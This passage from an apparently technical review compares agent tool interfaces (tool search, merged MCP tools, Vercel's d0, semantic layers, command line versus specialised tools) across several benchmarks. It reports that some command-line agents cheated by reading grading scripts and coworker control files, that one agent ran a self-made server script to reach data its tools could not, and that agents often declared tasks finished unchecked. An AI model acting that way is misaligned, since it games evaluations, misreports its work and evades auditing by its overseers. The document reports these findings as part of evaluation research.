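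| GPT-5.5 | −8.6% | −10.9% | −7.3% | −5.4% |
| Claude models | −11.1% | −18.0% | −2.5% | not given |

For Claude models, Copilot later moved the tool search onto the user's computer and replaced word matching with embeddings. This cut median completion time by a further 2.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.3% with Sonnet 4.6.

Savings can be much larger for an agent with many servers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, and tool search reduced total tokens by 47%, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example of an agent with more than 50 tools that uses about 77,000 tokens before starting work, which tool search reduces to 8,700. The typical Copilot user probably has fewer extra tools, and much of the text in a coding session is code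 and conversation, which tool search doesn't shorten.

The effect on accuracy is less consistent. GPT-5.4 did equally well with and without tool search in OpenAI's test. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that tool search raised accuracy on its internal tests from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% with Opus 4.5, but it didn't say how many tools or tasks the tests included. Opus 4.5 gained about a third as many points as Opus 4, perhaps because it already chose better from the full list. GPT-5.4 may have gained nothing for the same reason, though the tests were different.

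Anthropic lists tool search as available for its latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but its documentation gives no accuracy results for them. Anthropic warns there that Claude chooses tools less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50, but doesn't specify which Claude models. Caldwell and U say that GitHub checks most changes to make sure task success doesn't fall, but they give no success rates for tool search. The case for tool search on current models therefore rests mainly on cost and speed.

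Shortlists help little when an agent has few tools, because looking up a tool for the first time takes an extra exchange with the model. GitHub says Copilot's command-line version loads every tool when there are fewer than about 30.

### Blocking tools without removing them

A harness could also change the tool list at every step, but this is expensive. The discount for reusing stored text applies only while the start of a request matches the start of an earlier one. Tool definitions usually come near the start, so if one changes, the provider has to reprocess everything after it, including the history of the task.

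*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the cost of changing the tool list affected the design of Manus, a general-purpose agent. At the time, Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million tokens of stored input. A Manus task takes about 50 tool calls. If the input averages 50,000 tokens per call, it costs about $0.75 per task when the provider can reuse nearly all of it, and $7.50 when a changing tool list prevents reuse.

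Ji also found that removing tools caused errors. The history still contained calls to tools that were no longer defined, so the model sometimes invented actions or wrote calls in the wrong format.

Manus therefore keeps the list unchanged and blocks tools while the model is writing. This is the action masking used in game-playing agents, applied to the tokens in a tool's name. In Manus, the names of all browser tools begin with `browser_`, and those of command-line tools begin with `shell_`. To restrict the model to the browser, the harness writes the start of the call, up to `browser_`, so the model can only complete it with the name of a browser tool. The harness can also require a call without specifying which tool, or let the model decide whether to call one.

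Blocking prevents a wrong choice but doesn't shorten the text, so it can't help with a catalogue too large for the context window. It suits an agent with a moderate number of tools, only some of which make sense at a given step. Ji gives no success rates for Manus with and without blocking, so the evidence for it is one team's experience.

Anthropic launched tool search four months after Ji's article, and it avoids both problems he raised. The harness adds each new tool definition to the end of the conversation, so the cached part stays the same, and a tool remains available once the model has found it. Caldwell and U report that about 94% of the input to Claude models in Copilot now comes from the cache.

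### Merging overlapping tools

Builders can also shorten the catalogue. Most MCP servers give agents access to an existing web service, which offers separate operations such as "list all projects" and "fetch one project". *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 servers with the services behind them. The median server offered 19% of the available operations, and about 90% of tools carried out exactly one operation.

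The other tools each combined several operations. The most common type merged a list operation with the matching fetch operation by making the identifier optional, so the model gets one item if it supplies an identifier and the list otherwise. Others combined different views of the same data, or several changes to the same item. For example, the security company GitGuardian has a `manage_incident` tool that can assign, resolve, ignore or reopen an incident.

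Mastouri and colleagues built a program that applies these habits automatically. It first removes operations that developers usually leave out, including logging in, managing users, changing settings and deleting data. It then merges matching list and fetch operations. Across 77 services, the median number of tools fell from 73 to 49, and all 232 merged operations they tested worked as before.

Merging accounted for only 486 of the 2,122 tools that disappeared, and the program dropped the rest. An agent that needs to add a user or delete a record would lose tools it needs, so the fall in the median shouldn't be read as the removal of duplicates.

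The study also didn't test whether models work better with the merged tools. Merging can move a decision from the tool list into the arguments, where the model can still get it wrong. With `manage_incident`, the model no longer has to choose between five tools, but it could still resolve an incident that it should have reopened. Merging list and fetch operations is less risky, because the model only has to supply an identifier if it has one. Li and colleagues took the opposite approach at Alibaba, making one tool for each operation so that both the choice of tool and the arguments would be less ambiguous.

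Only 26% of the 87 servers that relied entirely on such web services let users switch off individual tools, so most people who connect one have to rely on their harness to keep the tool list short.

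## A database agent cut from seventeen tools to two

When builders argue for giving agents fewer tools, they most often cite d0, a data agent at the web-hosting company Vercel. Employees ask it questions in Slack, and it answers by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. In December 2025, Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* reported that d0 became faster and more accurate after the company deleted nearly all of the agent's specialised tools.

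### The old design and the new one

Vercel's old agent had 17 tools, and their names suggest that each handled one stage of answering a question. Some, such as `SearchCatalog` and `LoadEntityDetails`, looked up Vercel's descriptions of its data. `JoinPathFinder` worked out how to connect tables, `GenerateAnalysisPlan` and `FinalizeQueryPlan` handled planning, `SyntaxValidator` checked the SQL, and `ExecuteSQL` ran it. Vercel built these tools because it expected the model to get lost in a complex database, connect tables wrongly or invent table names. It also wrote long instructions for the model and code to choose what information the model saw. Vercel had to adjust all of this again for each new model.

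Vercel says it cut the agent to "a single tool", a command line, but its published code lists two. `ExecuteCommand` runs text commands, and `ExecuteSQL` is kept from the old design. The descriptions of the data are now ordinary files. The model, Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions, explores them with commands such as `ls`, which lists files, and `grep`, which searches them for a word. To answer a question about revenue by region, for example, it could search the files for "revenue", read the definition it finds, and write the query.

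Vercel compared the two designs on five questions that it calls representative.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

Vercel gives the token saving as 37%, though these rounded averages imply 40%. On the question the old agent got wrong, it took 724 seconds and 100 steps before failing, while the new agent succeeded in 141 seconds and 19 steps. The old agent's average of 12 steps must leave out that run, since including it would make the average over five runs at least 20. If the average time includes it, the old agent took about 163 seconds on each of the other four questions and the new one about 62, so the new design would still be 2.6 times as fast on those four.

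### How little five questions can prove

The accuracy result depends on a single question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula for error bars fails on small tests. For an agent that gets five out of five, it gives an error bar of zero width, as if five questions had proved the agent perfect. They recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which gives these 95% ranges for an agent's long-run accuracy:

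| Questions in the test | Range if 80% are correct | Range if 100% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% to 96% | 57% to 100% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |

With five questions, the two ranges overlap almost entirely. An agent that answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run would get all five right about a third of the time.

Giving both agents the same questions normally makes a comparison more sensitive, but five questions are too few for any result to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even if the old agent had failed all five and the new one had answered all five correctly, the standard exact test for paired results would give p = 0.06.

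The speed figures are better evidence because the differences are large and Vercel reports that the new agent did better in every comparison. A proper accuracy test would also be easy to arrange. Vercel's *1,200 analytics requests a day* reports that the company's analytics agent now handles that volume, so a few hours of traffic would supply a hundred questions. Other researchers have since run much larger tests of the command line on office tasks.

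### Fewer tools and a wider action space

Vercel gave the agent fewer tools but let it do more. The old lookup tools returned only what their designers had planned for. With a command line, the agent can search any file for any text, combine commands or write a short script. What it could do with the database changed much less, because both versions could run SQL.

Vercel limited the risks in other ways. The command line runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds copies of the files, so a mistaken command shouldn't damage anything outside it. Vercel also says the agent reaches the database through a read-only schema. So although the agent can do many more things, few of them could cause lasting harm.

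The shorter tool list probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Seventeen tools is already a fairly short list, and an older Claude model coped with more than 220 in MCPVerse. A failed run of 100 steps looks more like an agent stuck in a procedure than one that picked the wrong tool, although Vercel doesn't describe what happened. Vercel also removed the long instructions and the code that preselected information, and either change could have helped. Adding the command line to the old agent without deleting anything would show how much of the gain came from the wider range of actions it allows.

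OpenAI's experience with its own data agent was similar in some respects. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that tools with overlapping functions confused the agent, so they restricted and merged some of them. They also found that detailed instructions led the agent down wrong paths and that general guidance worked better. But they didn't replace its specialised search with a command line. The agent has 70,000 datasets to search, and it uses embeddings to retrieve descriptions of them. Xu and colleagues give no figures for any of these changes.

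### Well-documented data

Vercel says the new design worked only because its data files were already good documentation. The files form a semantic layer, which explains what the data mean in business terms, defines measures such as revenue, and specifies how tables connect. Vercel warns that with badly named and undocumented data, a command line would only produce bad queries faster.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, measured how much such definitions help. They asked three models 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables, and scored the answers to 99 of them. Each model had one attempt per question and no tools. It saw only the schema (the formal list of tables and columns) in one condition, and the schema plus a document of about 2,200 tokens explaining the data in the other.

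| Model | Schema only | Schema and document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

One table, for example, recorded the stock in each shop every day. Models without the document often added up the stock from every day and got totals roughly 1,000 times too large. The document included an instruction to use the latest day. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and d0's files are in Cube's format. Their comparison is still well controlled because only the document changed. They also published the questions and answers.

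Good documentation alone can't explain why the new d0 beat the old one, since the old agent had tools for looking up the same kind of information. Vercel's explanation is that those tools summarised files the model could have read itself. The quality of Vercel's files still limits how far the result applies to other companies.

The result may also depend on the model. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model the description of a 24-table database. In one, the model searched files containing the description with `grep` and a reading tool, much as d0 does. In the other, the model had the whole description in its prompt and no tools.

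Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were 2.7 percentage points more accurate when they searched the files than when they had the description in their prompt. Open-weight models were 7.7 points less accurate on average with file search, though two of the five showed almost no difference. Qwen3-32B did worst, falling from 70.9% to 48.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in d0, scored 89.0% with file search, but McMillan didn't test it with the description in its prompt. He also didn't test specialised lookup tools like those Vercel deleted, so his study can't show whether deleting them was right. It does suggest that a team with a weaker model should be wary of copying d0.

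### A database against a command line

Vercel's account encouraged a more general belief that an agent needs only a command line and a set of files. Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, checked this with Vercel's help in January 2026. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) describes the test, which used GitHub issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes to code). The easiest questions required a count, such as how many open issues mention "security". A harder one required finding bugs that one person had reported and another had later claimed to fix.

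Three agents had access to the same data. The first could send SQL queries to a database. The second had a command line and a large collection of files, and the third could only search and read those files.

| Agent | Correct | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Basic file tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |
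| Command line | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

The command line allowed the most actions and gave the worst accuracy. The model wrote sophisticated commands, so a lack of skill seems unlikely to explain the result. A database is built for questions like these and can count every matching issue with one query. An agent with only files has to find those issues, extract the relevant fields and combine the results itself, and it can make a mistake at each step.

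But some of the gap came from faults in the test. The collection held 68,000 files, and commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a ten-second limit because the command-line software was slow at checking so many files. The agent also didn't know how the data in the files was organised. Telling it helped but didn't close the gap. Goyal and Vercel then found five questions with ambiguous or wrong expected answers. On some questions, the command-line agent had lost marks for finding valid results that were missing from the answer key. They also found a loading error that put some results off by one.

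The database agent's perfect score is therefore a little suspicious, because the answer key had mistakes in it. Whoever wrote the key may have used similar queries, or the scoring may have been lenient. Goyal reports that the gap narrowed considerably after the repairs, but he doesn't give the new scores or the number of questions in the test, so the original table is weak evidence about the size of the database's advantage.

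A fourth agent had both the database and the command line, and Goyal found it the most reliable. It often answered a question with SQL and then searched the files to check the result. It reached 100% consistently, while the agent with SQL alone occasionally made mistakes.

The check helps because the two methods tend to fail in different ways. A query can run without error and still leave out issues because of one badly chosen condition. A text search of the files doesn't use that condition, so it can find the missing issues and prompt the agent to correct the query. If SQL alone gave wrong answers to 4% of questions, and checking corrected three-quarters of them, 1% of answers would still be wrong. With both methods, the agent used about twice as many tokens as with SQL alone, because it had to choose between tools and do part of the work twice.

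This result fits d0 better than it first seems, because d0 also combines a command line with a SQL tool. It uses the command line to read about the data and SQL to query them, whereas Braintrust's weakest agent had to use the command line for both. But d0's files describe the data without containing the records, so d0 can't check its answers against them as Braintrust's combined agent could.

### A restricted query layer

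SQL is a broad tool because an agent can use it to query almost anything in a database. Some companies turn the semantic layer from documentation into a narrower tool that accepts only measures and categories people have defined in advance. For a question about total premiums per policy holder, the model names the measure (premiums) and the category (policy holder), and ordinary software writes the SQL. This prevents the model from joining tables incorrectly, though it can still name the wrong measure.

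dbt Labs, which sells such a layer, compared it with free SQL on 11 questions about an insurance company's data. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, lead with scores of 98.2% and 100% for the layer and 90.0% and 84.1% for free SQL. These come from a version of the database that dbt Labs had changed after the first results. On the original database, the layer couldn't answer three of the questions at all, because they required following too many links between tables.

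The table below separates these cases. Each model answered every question 20 times.

| Questions | Free SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Free SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer, Sonnet | Layer, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 within the layer's scope | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 outside it | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11, original database | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, changed database | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

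The layer covered 73% of the questions, answering all of those correctly and none of the others. Free SQL could attempt every question but got about a third of them wrong. At these success rates, the layer stays ahead overall only while about two-thirds or more of the questions fall within its scope.

To change the database, dbt Labs had a language model create three new tables that combined related data, along with matching definitions for the layer, so that the layer could answer the three missing questions. Free SQL improved by 20 to 26 points on the new tables. With Sonnet, the layer led by 8.2 points both before and after the change.

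A score of zero on questions outside the layer's scope is also less harmful than it looks, because the layer returns an error and the user knows there is no answer, while free SQL tends to return a plausible wrong number. The layer can still mislead users if the model picks the wrong measure, since it will correctly calculate that measure and return no error. Ganz and Perigaud's claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" is therefore too strong. In a smaller comparison with five runs per question, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% with the layer, even on questions within its scope.

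The layer's advantage may come partly from information that free SQL lacked. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) found that the schema dbt Labs published for the test was missing a table. Four of the 11 questions depend on a link that normally runs through that table. A model writing free SQL has to guess the link, whereas the layer already defines how the tables connect. Sonnet's 62.5% equals five questions out of eight, so it may have missed the same three every time, which would be expected if the schema lacked something they needed.

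Muller-Molina's company, Bodo, makes another restricted query language, PyDough. His system answered correctly in all 220 runs on the original database, which lacked the three extra tables. But it also analysed the data beforehand, wrote several versions of each query and compared their results, so the score can't be attributed to the restricted language alone.

All these figures come from 11 questions. Twenty runs measure how consistently a model answers those questions, but not how well it would answer others. The models are also improving at free SQL. On the eight questions within the layer's scope, GPT-4 got 26.9% right in 2023, less than half of Sonnet's score in 2026. The layer's lead on those questions fell from 56 points to 37.5 with Sonnet and 49 with Codex.

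A restricted layer also did well in a larger test. The agent in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) has one tool, as Vercel says d0 does, but its tool is far narrower. The model writes a short query in business terms, software turns it into verified pieces of SQL, and the model builds the final query from those pieces. The agent correctly answered 94.15% of 547 questions on Spider 2.0, a benchmark based on real company databases, far more than systems given only the schema.

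Maintaining the layer without fitting it too closely to the test questions remains a problem, according to the paper. dbt Labs' changed database has this weakness because dbt designed its three new tables around the benchmark's questions. A company can't design its layer around questions that its employees haven't asked yet, so it should expect lower coverage than in the final row of dbt's results.

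## Office tasks: specialised tools against a command line

Data agents mostly answer questions, but office work also involves sending messages, editing documents and moving information between applications. Specialised tools might help most with this kind of work. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, a Microsoft study, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this on two benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

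TheAgentCompany simulates a software company. Its 174 tasks involve a chat service (Rocket.Chat), a file store (ownCloud), a code host (GitLab), a project tracker (Plane) and 17 coworkers played by GPT-5. An agent earns partial credit for each checkpoint it reaches. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a business in a spreadsheet. A language model grades the results against a list of criteria.

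### One task, five interfaces

One task in TheAgentCompany is to screen résumés in ownCloud against hiring requirements in Rocket.Chat. How the agent can do this depends on its interface:

- **Specialised tools:** The agent has 60 tools. It could read the requirements with `rocketchat_get_channel_history`, find the résumés with `owncloud_list_directory`, and open them one by one with `owncloud_read_pdf`.
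- **Command line:** The agent writes its own commands to contact both services. A single script could download every résumé and search the text.
- **Both:** The agent could read the chat with a specialised tool and process the résumés with a script.
- **Command line with saved scripts:** The agent also has a folder that it keeps from task to task, and its instructions encourage it to save useful scripts there. It could reuse a résumé reader that it wrote for an earlier task.
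- **Programmatic tool calling:** The agent writes a Python program that can call the 60 tools as functions, for example in a loop over all the résumés. The program has no other way to act.

For APEX-Agents, the specialised tools were 20 that came with the benchmark, for files, documents, mail, chat and calendars.

The tables show average scores, with 95% intervals in brackets, and average tokens per task.

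| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | Tokens | GPT-5.5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 945,000 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 465,000 |
| Command line | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 264,000 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 377,000 |
| Both | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 569,000 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 508,000 |
| Command line with saved scripts | 67.1% (61.2–72.7) | 249,000 | 66.4% (61.0–71.8) | 436,000 |
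| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 406,000 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 242,000 |

| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | Tokens | GPT-5.5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 397,000 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 328,000 |
| Command line | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 215,000 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) | 176,000 |
| Both | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 396,000 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) | 257,000 |
| Command line with saved scripts | 46.9% (43.3–50.7) | 237,000 | 45.9% (42.2–49.7) | 228,000 |
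| Programmatic tool calling | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 337,000 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 256,000 |

The command line beat the specialised tools by more than 20 points on TheAgentCompany and by 5 to 7 points on APEX-Agents, and used fewer tokens every time. With Opus 4.8, it raised the share of TheAgentCompany tasks that the agent completed in full from 24.1% to 50.6%.

### Sixty extra tools did little harm

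The agent with only the command line has one tool, while the agent that also has the specialised tools has 61. If long tool lists did serious damage, the second agent should score clearly lower. Mak and colleagues compared the two task by task and found an average difference of 0.6 points on TheAgentCompany, with an interval from 3.0 points worse to 1.9 points better. On APEX-Agents, which added 20 tools, the difference was 0.2 points. A longer list may still cause a small loss, but it would be far smaller than the gap between the command line and the specialised tools.

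The extra tools more than doubled Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany and raised the estimated cost of a task from $0.37 to $0.55.

The agent with both specialised tools and a command line used the specialised tools for much of its work and still matched the agent that had only the command line. On TheAgentCompany it typically made 13 or 14 calls per task, of which only about six went to the command line. On APEX-Agents, about three of 11 or 12 did. These models could evidently work with a list of 61 tools.

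Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a small test in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. When they raised the number of tool definitions to 128, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.9%, a difference of one request out of 31. But the added tools came from unrelated fields, so they were easier to rule out than near-duplicates would be.

### Programmatic tool calling

Anthropic illustrates programmatic tool calling with an agent that must find which team members exceeded their travel budget. The agent has three tools, which list a department's staff, fetch one person's expenses, and give the budget for a job level. With ordinary tool calls, checking a team of 20 takes 20 expense lookups. These put more than 2,000 expense items into the context window, and the model has to add them up itself.

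With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares each total with the budget. The program pauses at each tool call while the harness runs the tool and returns the result. Only the names and totals of two or three people reach the model.

The developer decides which tools a program may call in both Anthropic's version and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, where the model writes JavaScript. Anthropic measured a 37% reduction in token use on complex research tasks. It expects little benefit for single quick lookups or for tasks where the model should examine the intermediate results.

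Programmatic tool calling helps explain why the command line did so well. A command line lets an agent combine many steps in one program and do things that no tool designer planned for. Programmatic tool calling offers only the first advantage, so it should have closed most of the gap if that advantage were the main one.

Letting the agent call the specialised tools through programs closed very little of the gap with the command line. On TheAgentCompany, averaged over both models, programs scored 3.5 points higher than direct tool calls, while the command line scored 24.6 points higher. The gain from programs came entirely from Opus 4.8. On APEX-Agents, programs scored 1.5 points lower than direct calls, though the interval included zero. Most of the command line's lead must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is the limited range of actions the specialised tools cover.

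But the programs also failed often, which could have hidden some of their benefit. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of them ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of direct calls. A typical program made two tool calls. If each call had independently succeeded 93.3% of the time, 87% of programs would have worked. The additional failures probably came from the programs themselves. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble coordinating calls and handling errors partway through.

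Patel and colleagues' main test suggests that recent models can write function calls in code. They gave 14 models 309 requests and compared programs with direct calls. Programs did at least as well as direct calls for 11 models, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% either way. Three older OpenAI models did much worse with programs, mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and the code wouldn't run. The functions in this test were stand-ins that only returned their own arguments, so the programs never had to handle real results. An agent in TheAgentCompany, however, has to write code for output it may not have seen yet.

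APEX-Agents is a better test of whether program failures explain the scores. Programs there succeeded 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than two direct calls in a row would both have succeeded (about 83%), but using them still did not improve scores. Failed programs therefore probably lowered scores somewhat on TheAgentCompany, but they can't be the whole explanation. They also can't explain why direct tool calls scored so low, since direct calls succeeded about as often as shell commands.

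### What the specialised tools couldn't do

None of the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany runs code, so the agent could read files, write them and upload them to GitLab, but it couldn't test the programs it wrote. The command line's lead was largest on software engineering tasks. In corporate law, where the work is mostly reading and reasoning, all five interfaces scored about the same.

Mak and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts by cause. On TheAgentCompany, agents with only specialised tools mostly failed because they left work incomplete or ran into problems with access or their environment. Agents with a command line most often failed by declaring a task finished without checking it. On APEX-Agents, failing agents mostly missed requirements, misapplied professional rules, or gave wrong numbers or formats, whichever interface they used. A broader action space can't do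 much about such mistakes, which may be why the gap between interfaces was smaller on APEX-Agents.

Agents also saved some scripts that had no direct counterpart among the catalogue's specialised tools. In TheAgentCompany, they wrote scripts to read text from scanned pages and to create OpenDocument files, and in APEX-Agents they wrote one to search across office files.

But most of the popular scripts for TheAgentCompany duplicated tools in the catalogue. Among the 15 most used scripts, those with no equivalent tool made up about 7% of recorded uses, compared with 42% on APEX-Agents. If breadth explains the large gap on TheAgentCompany, much of what the specialised tools couldn't do must have been one-off work that agents had no reason to save as a script, such as running a test. Mak and colleagues didn't count how many tasks were impossible with the specialised tools, so we can't tell from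 their study whether breadth explains the gap.

### Counting the impossible tasks

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) made such a count for 729 tasks on the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, but they took the specialised tools unmodified from public MCP servers.

A third agent had a single tool, `api_call`, and no command line. The tool sends any request the agent writes to a platform's API, the interface through which other programs use the platform. A fourth agent used a web browser, as a person would. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

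| Interface | Number of tools | All 729 tasks | 444 tasks possible with every interface except `api_call`, which was not part of this comparison | Cost per task, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | 7 to 83, depending on platform | 32.9% | 51.6% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 21 | 72.2% | 69.6% | $3.29 |
| Command line | 1 | 72.7% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| `api_call` | 1 | 73.5% | not reported | $0.15 |

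The specialised tools for ServiceNow couldn't, for example, order from the service catalogue, read a dashboard chart or handle hardware records. These gaps ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Across all three platforms, excluding tasks that the specialised tools couldn't complete cuts the command line's lead from 39.8 points to 21.1, so missing tools explain roughly half of the lead.

Bechard and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to tools that were too rigid. For example, a tool for reporting an incident may let the agent fill in only a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens. If a task requires one of the other fields, the agent can't complete it even with the right tool.

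The number of tools predicts these results poorly. The agent completed 11.5% of tasks with ServiceNow's 83 specialised tools and 45.2% with GitLab's 81. The browser agent had 21 tools and did about as well as the agents with only one tool. ERPNext had only seven specialised tools, but they could create, read and update any type of record, and the agent using them came within 12 points of the command-line agent.

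The agent with `api_call` had no shell and did just as well, so access to the whole API seems to matter more than the shell itself. This is some evidence against the explanation that models do well with a command line because they have seen so many shell commands in training. However, models may know these APIs from training too, and the tasks were fairly simple. The tasks also made little use of a command line's other advantages, such as changing hundreds of records with one script or storing large results outside the context window.

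### The same actions in two formats

If the command line does better because it allows a wider range of actions, it should lose that advantage when both interfaces allow the same actions. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested this in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* with six models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, the simulated household, shop and laboratory from the action-blocking experiments. The models either called tools with typed arguments or wrote text commands, and the same software carried out the actions in both cases. The text commands came from a fixed list, so the models could not run arbitrary commands as they could on a real command line.

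Text commands scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons, and typed tools in eight. The largest difference was in ALFWorld, where Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with tools. Excluding that case, typed tools scored half a point higher on average. The format can greatly affect how well a particular model does on a particular task, but neither format was better overall. This is consistent with the breadth explanation, although the tasks were simple and most of the models were small.

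*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reliability on a software task with a real command line. Agents failed equally often with a 44-tool GitHub catalogue and with the command line, but the catalogue cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much.

### Results that favour a narrower interface

Some individual results in Shi and colleagues' study favour typed tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 67.2% in ALFWorld with typed tools and 56.7% with text commands. Since both formats allowed the same actions, the gain came from the format.

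Specialised tools can also outperform a command line when they are built for the specific task, such as the database queries in Goyal's test. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) reports that replacing a general shell with specialised tools improved an agent's repairs, but that was a coding task.

A wider action space can hurt a weak model. When *MyPCBench* (2026) added a command line for agents that work through a computer's screen, the small Qwen 3.5 9B scored 13.2 points lower on the benchmark's 184 tasks. Somewhat larger models coped better in Bechard and colleagues' tests, where Qwen3.6-27B completed 54.5% of tasks with a command line and 31.9% with specialised tools. But it trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, by 23 points with the command line and by only five with specialised tools. Specialised tools spare a weak model some of the work of learning how a platform operates,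 but in this test that didn't make up for what they couldn't do.

### Objections to the Microsoft study

TheAgentCompany has no tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools themselves and designed them around the benchmark's tasks. That should have helped the specialised tools, but a better set might still score higher. The tool editing in the Netflix study shows that such improvements are possible. A tool for running code would probably narrow the gap, but it would nearly be a command line itself. On APEX-Agents, where the tools came with the benchmark, the command line still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

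Agents with a command line also had more ways to cheat. During development, some took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. For the reported runs, Mak and colleagues blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the coworker files. If agents found other shortcuts, the scores for command-line agents are too high.

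Only two models took part, and Mak and colleagues caution that their recommendations may not hold for later ones.

### When rules require an approved list

Some companies can't let an agent run arbitrary commands because security or compliance rules require a fixed list of permitted actions. Mak and colleagues recommend programmatic tool calling for these companies, and the command line where a company can isolate it safely. Programmatic tool calling scored 7 to 8 points lower than the command line on APEX-Agents and 17 to 22 points lower on TheAgentCompany. But it used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools, with similar scores in most cases.

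A list of approved tools restricts an agent no more than the broadest tool on the list does. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' agent couldn't reach the data it needed with its specialised tools, so it used them to create a script on the platform's server and then ran it. This workaround was harder to audit than an ordinary API request would have been.

A list of permitted shell commands is weak protection too. Nearly all the command-line agent's calls on ServiceNow used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, and allowing it opens up the whole API. Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent's account can do, for example by making it read-only for research tasks. They also recommend running the agent in an isolated container that can contact only the platform, and having separate software hold the password and log every request. They didn't build these protections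 into their test system, so their results don't show that such an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

A tool like `api_call` might be a workable compromise. The agent gives the request type and address as separate arguments, so ordinary software could refuse every deletion or restrict the agent to certain records. Bechard and colleagues didn't test how many tasks the agent could still complete under such limits.

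## Data analysis without writing code

Companies that restrict AI agents to approved tools often do so to protect their data. Most AI systems for analysing tables write code, according to the survey *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026). That code could send records to an outside server, corrupt the data or fail in ways that are hard to audit. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter design, in which the model may not write code and can use only 100 approved tools.

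### A hard question and its chain of calls

The benchmark has 2,063 questions about 114 small tables. One easy question asks for the highest water use per person recorded in Japan. A hard question about the same table asks the agent to take the 90th percentile of agricultural water use in 2018 and divide it by the 10th percentile for industry. Before doing so, the agent must remove all rows where groundwater depletion is more than two standard deviations above the mean, then keep only the countries whose 2018 rainfall was below that year's median.

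Each tool does one small operation. For example, `get_mean` returns the average of a column, and `filter_rows` keeps the rows that meet one condition. `filter_rows` saves those rows in a new file with a random name and returns only the name, so the model doesn't see the rows themselves. A model could answer the hard question with a chain like this:

1. List the column names.
2. Get the mean depletion rate.
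3. Get its standard deviation.
4. Multiply the standard deviation by 2.
5. Add the result to the mean to get the cut-off.
6. Keep the rows at or below the cut-off.
7. From the new file, keep the rows for 2018.
8. Get the median rainfall.
9. Keep the rows with rainfall below the median.
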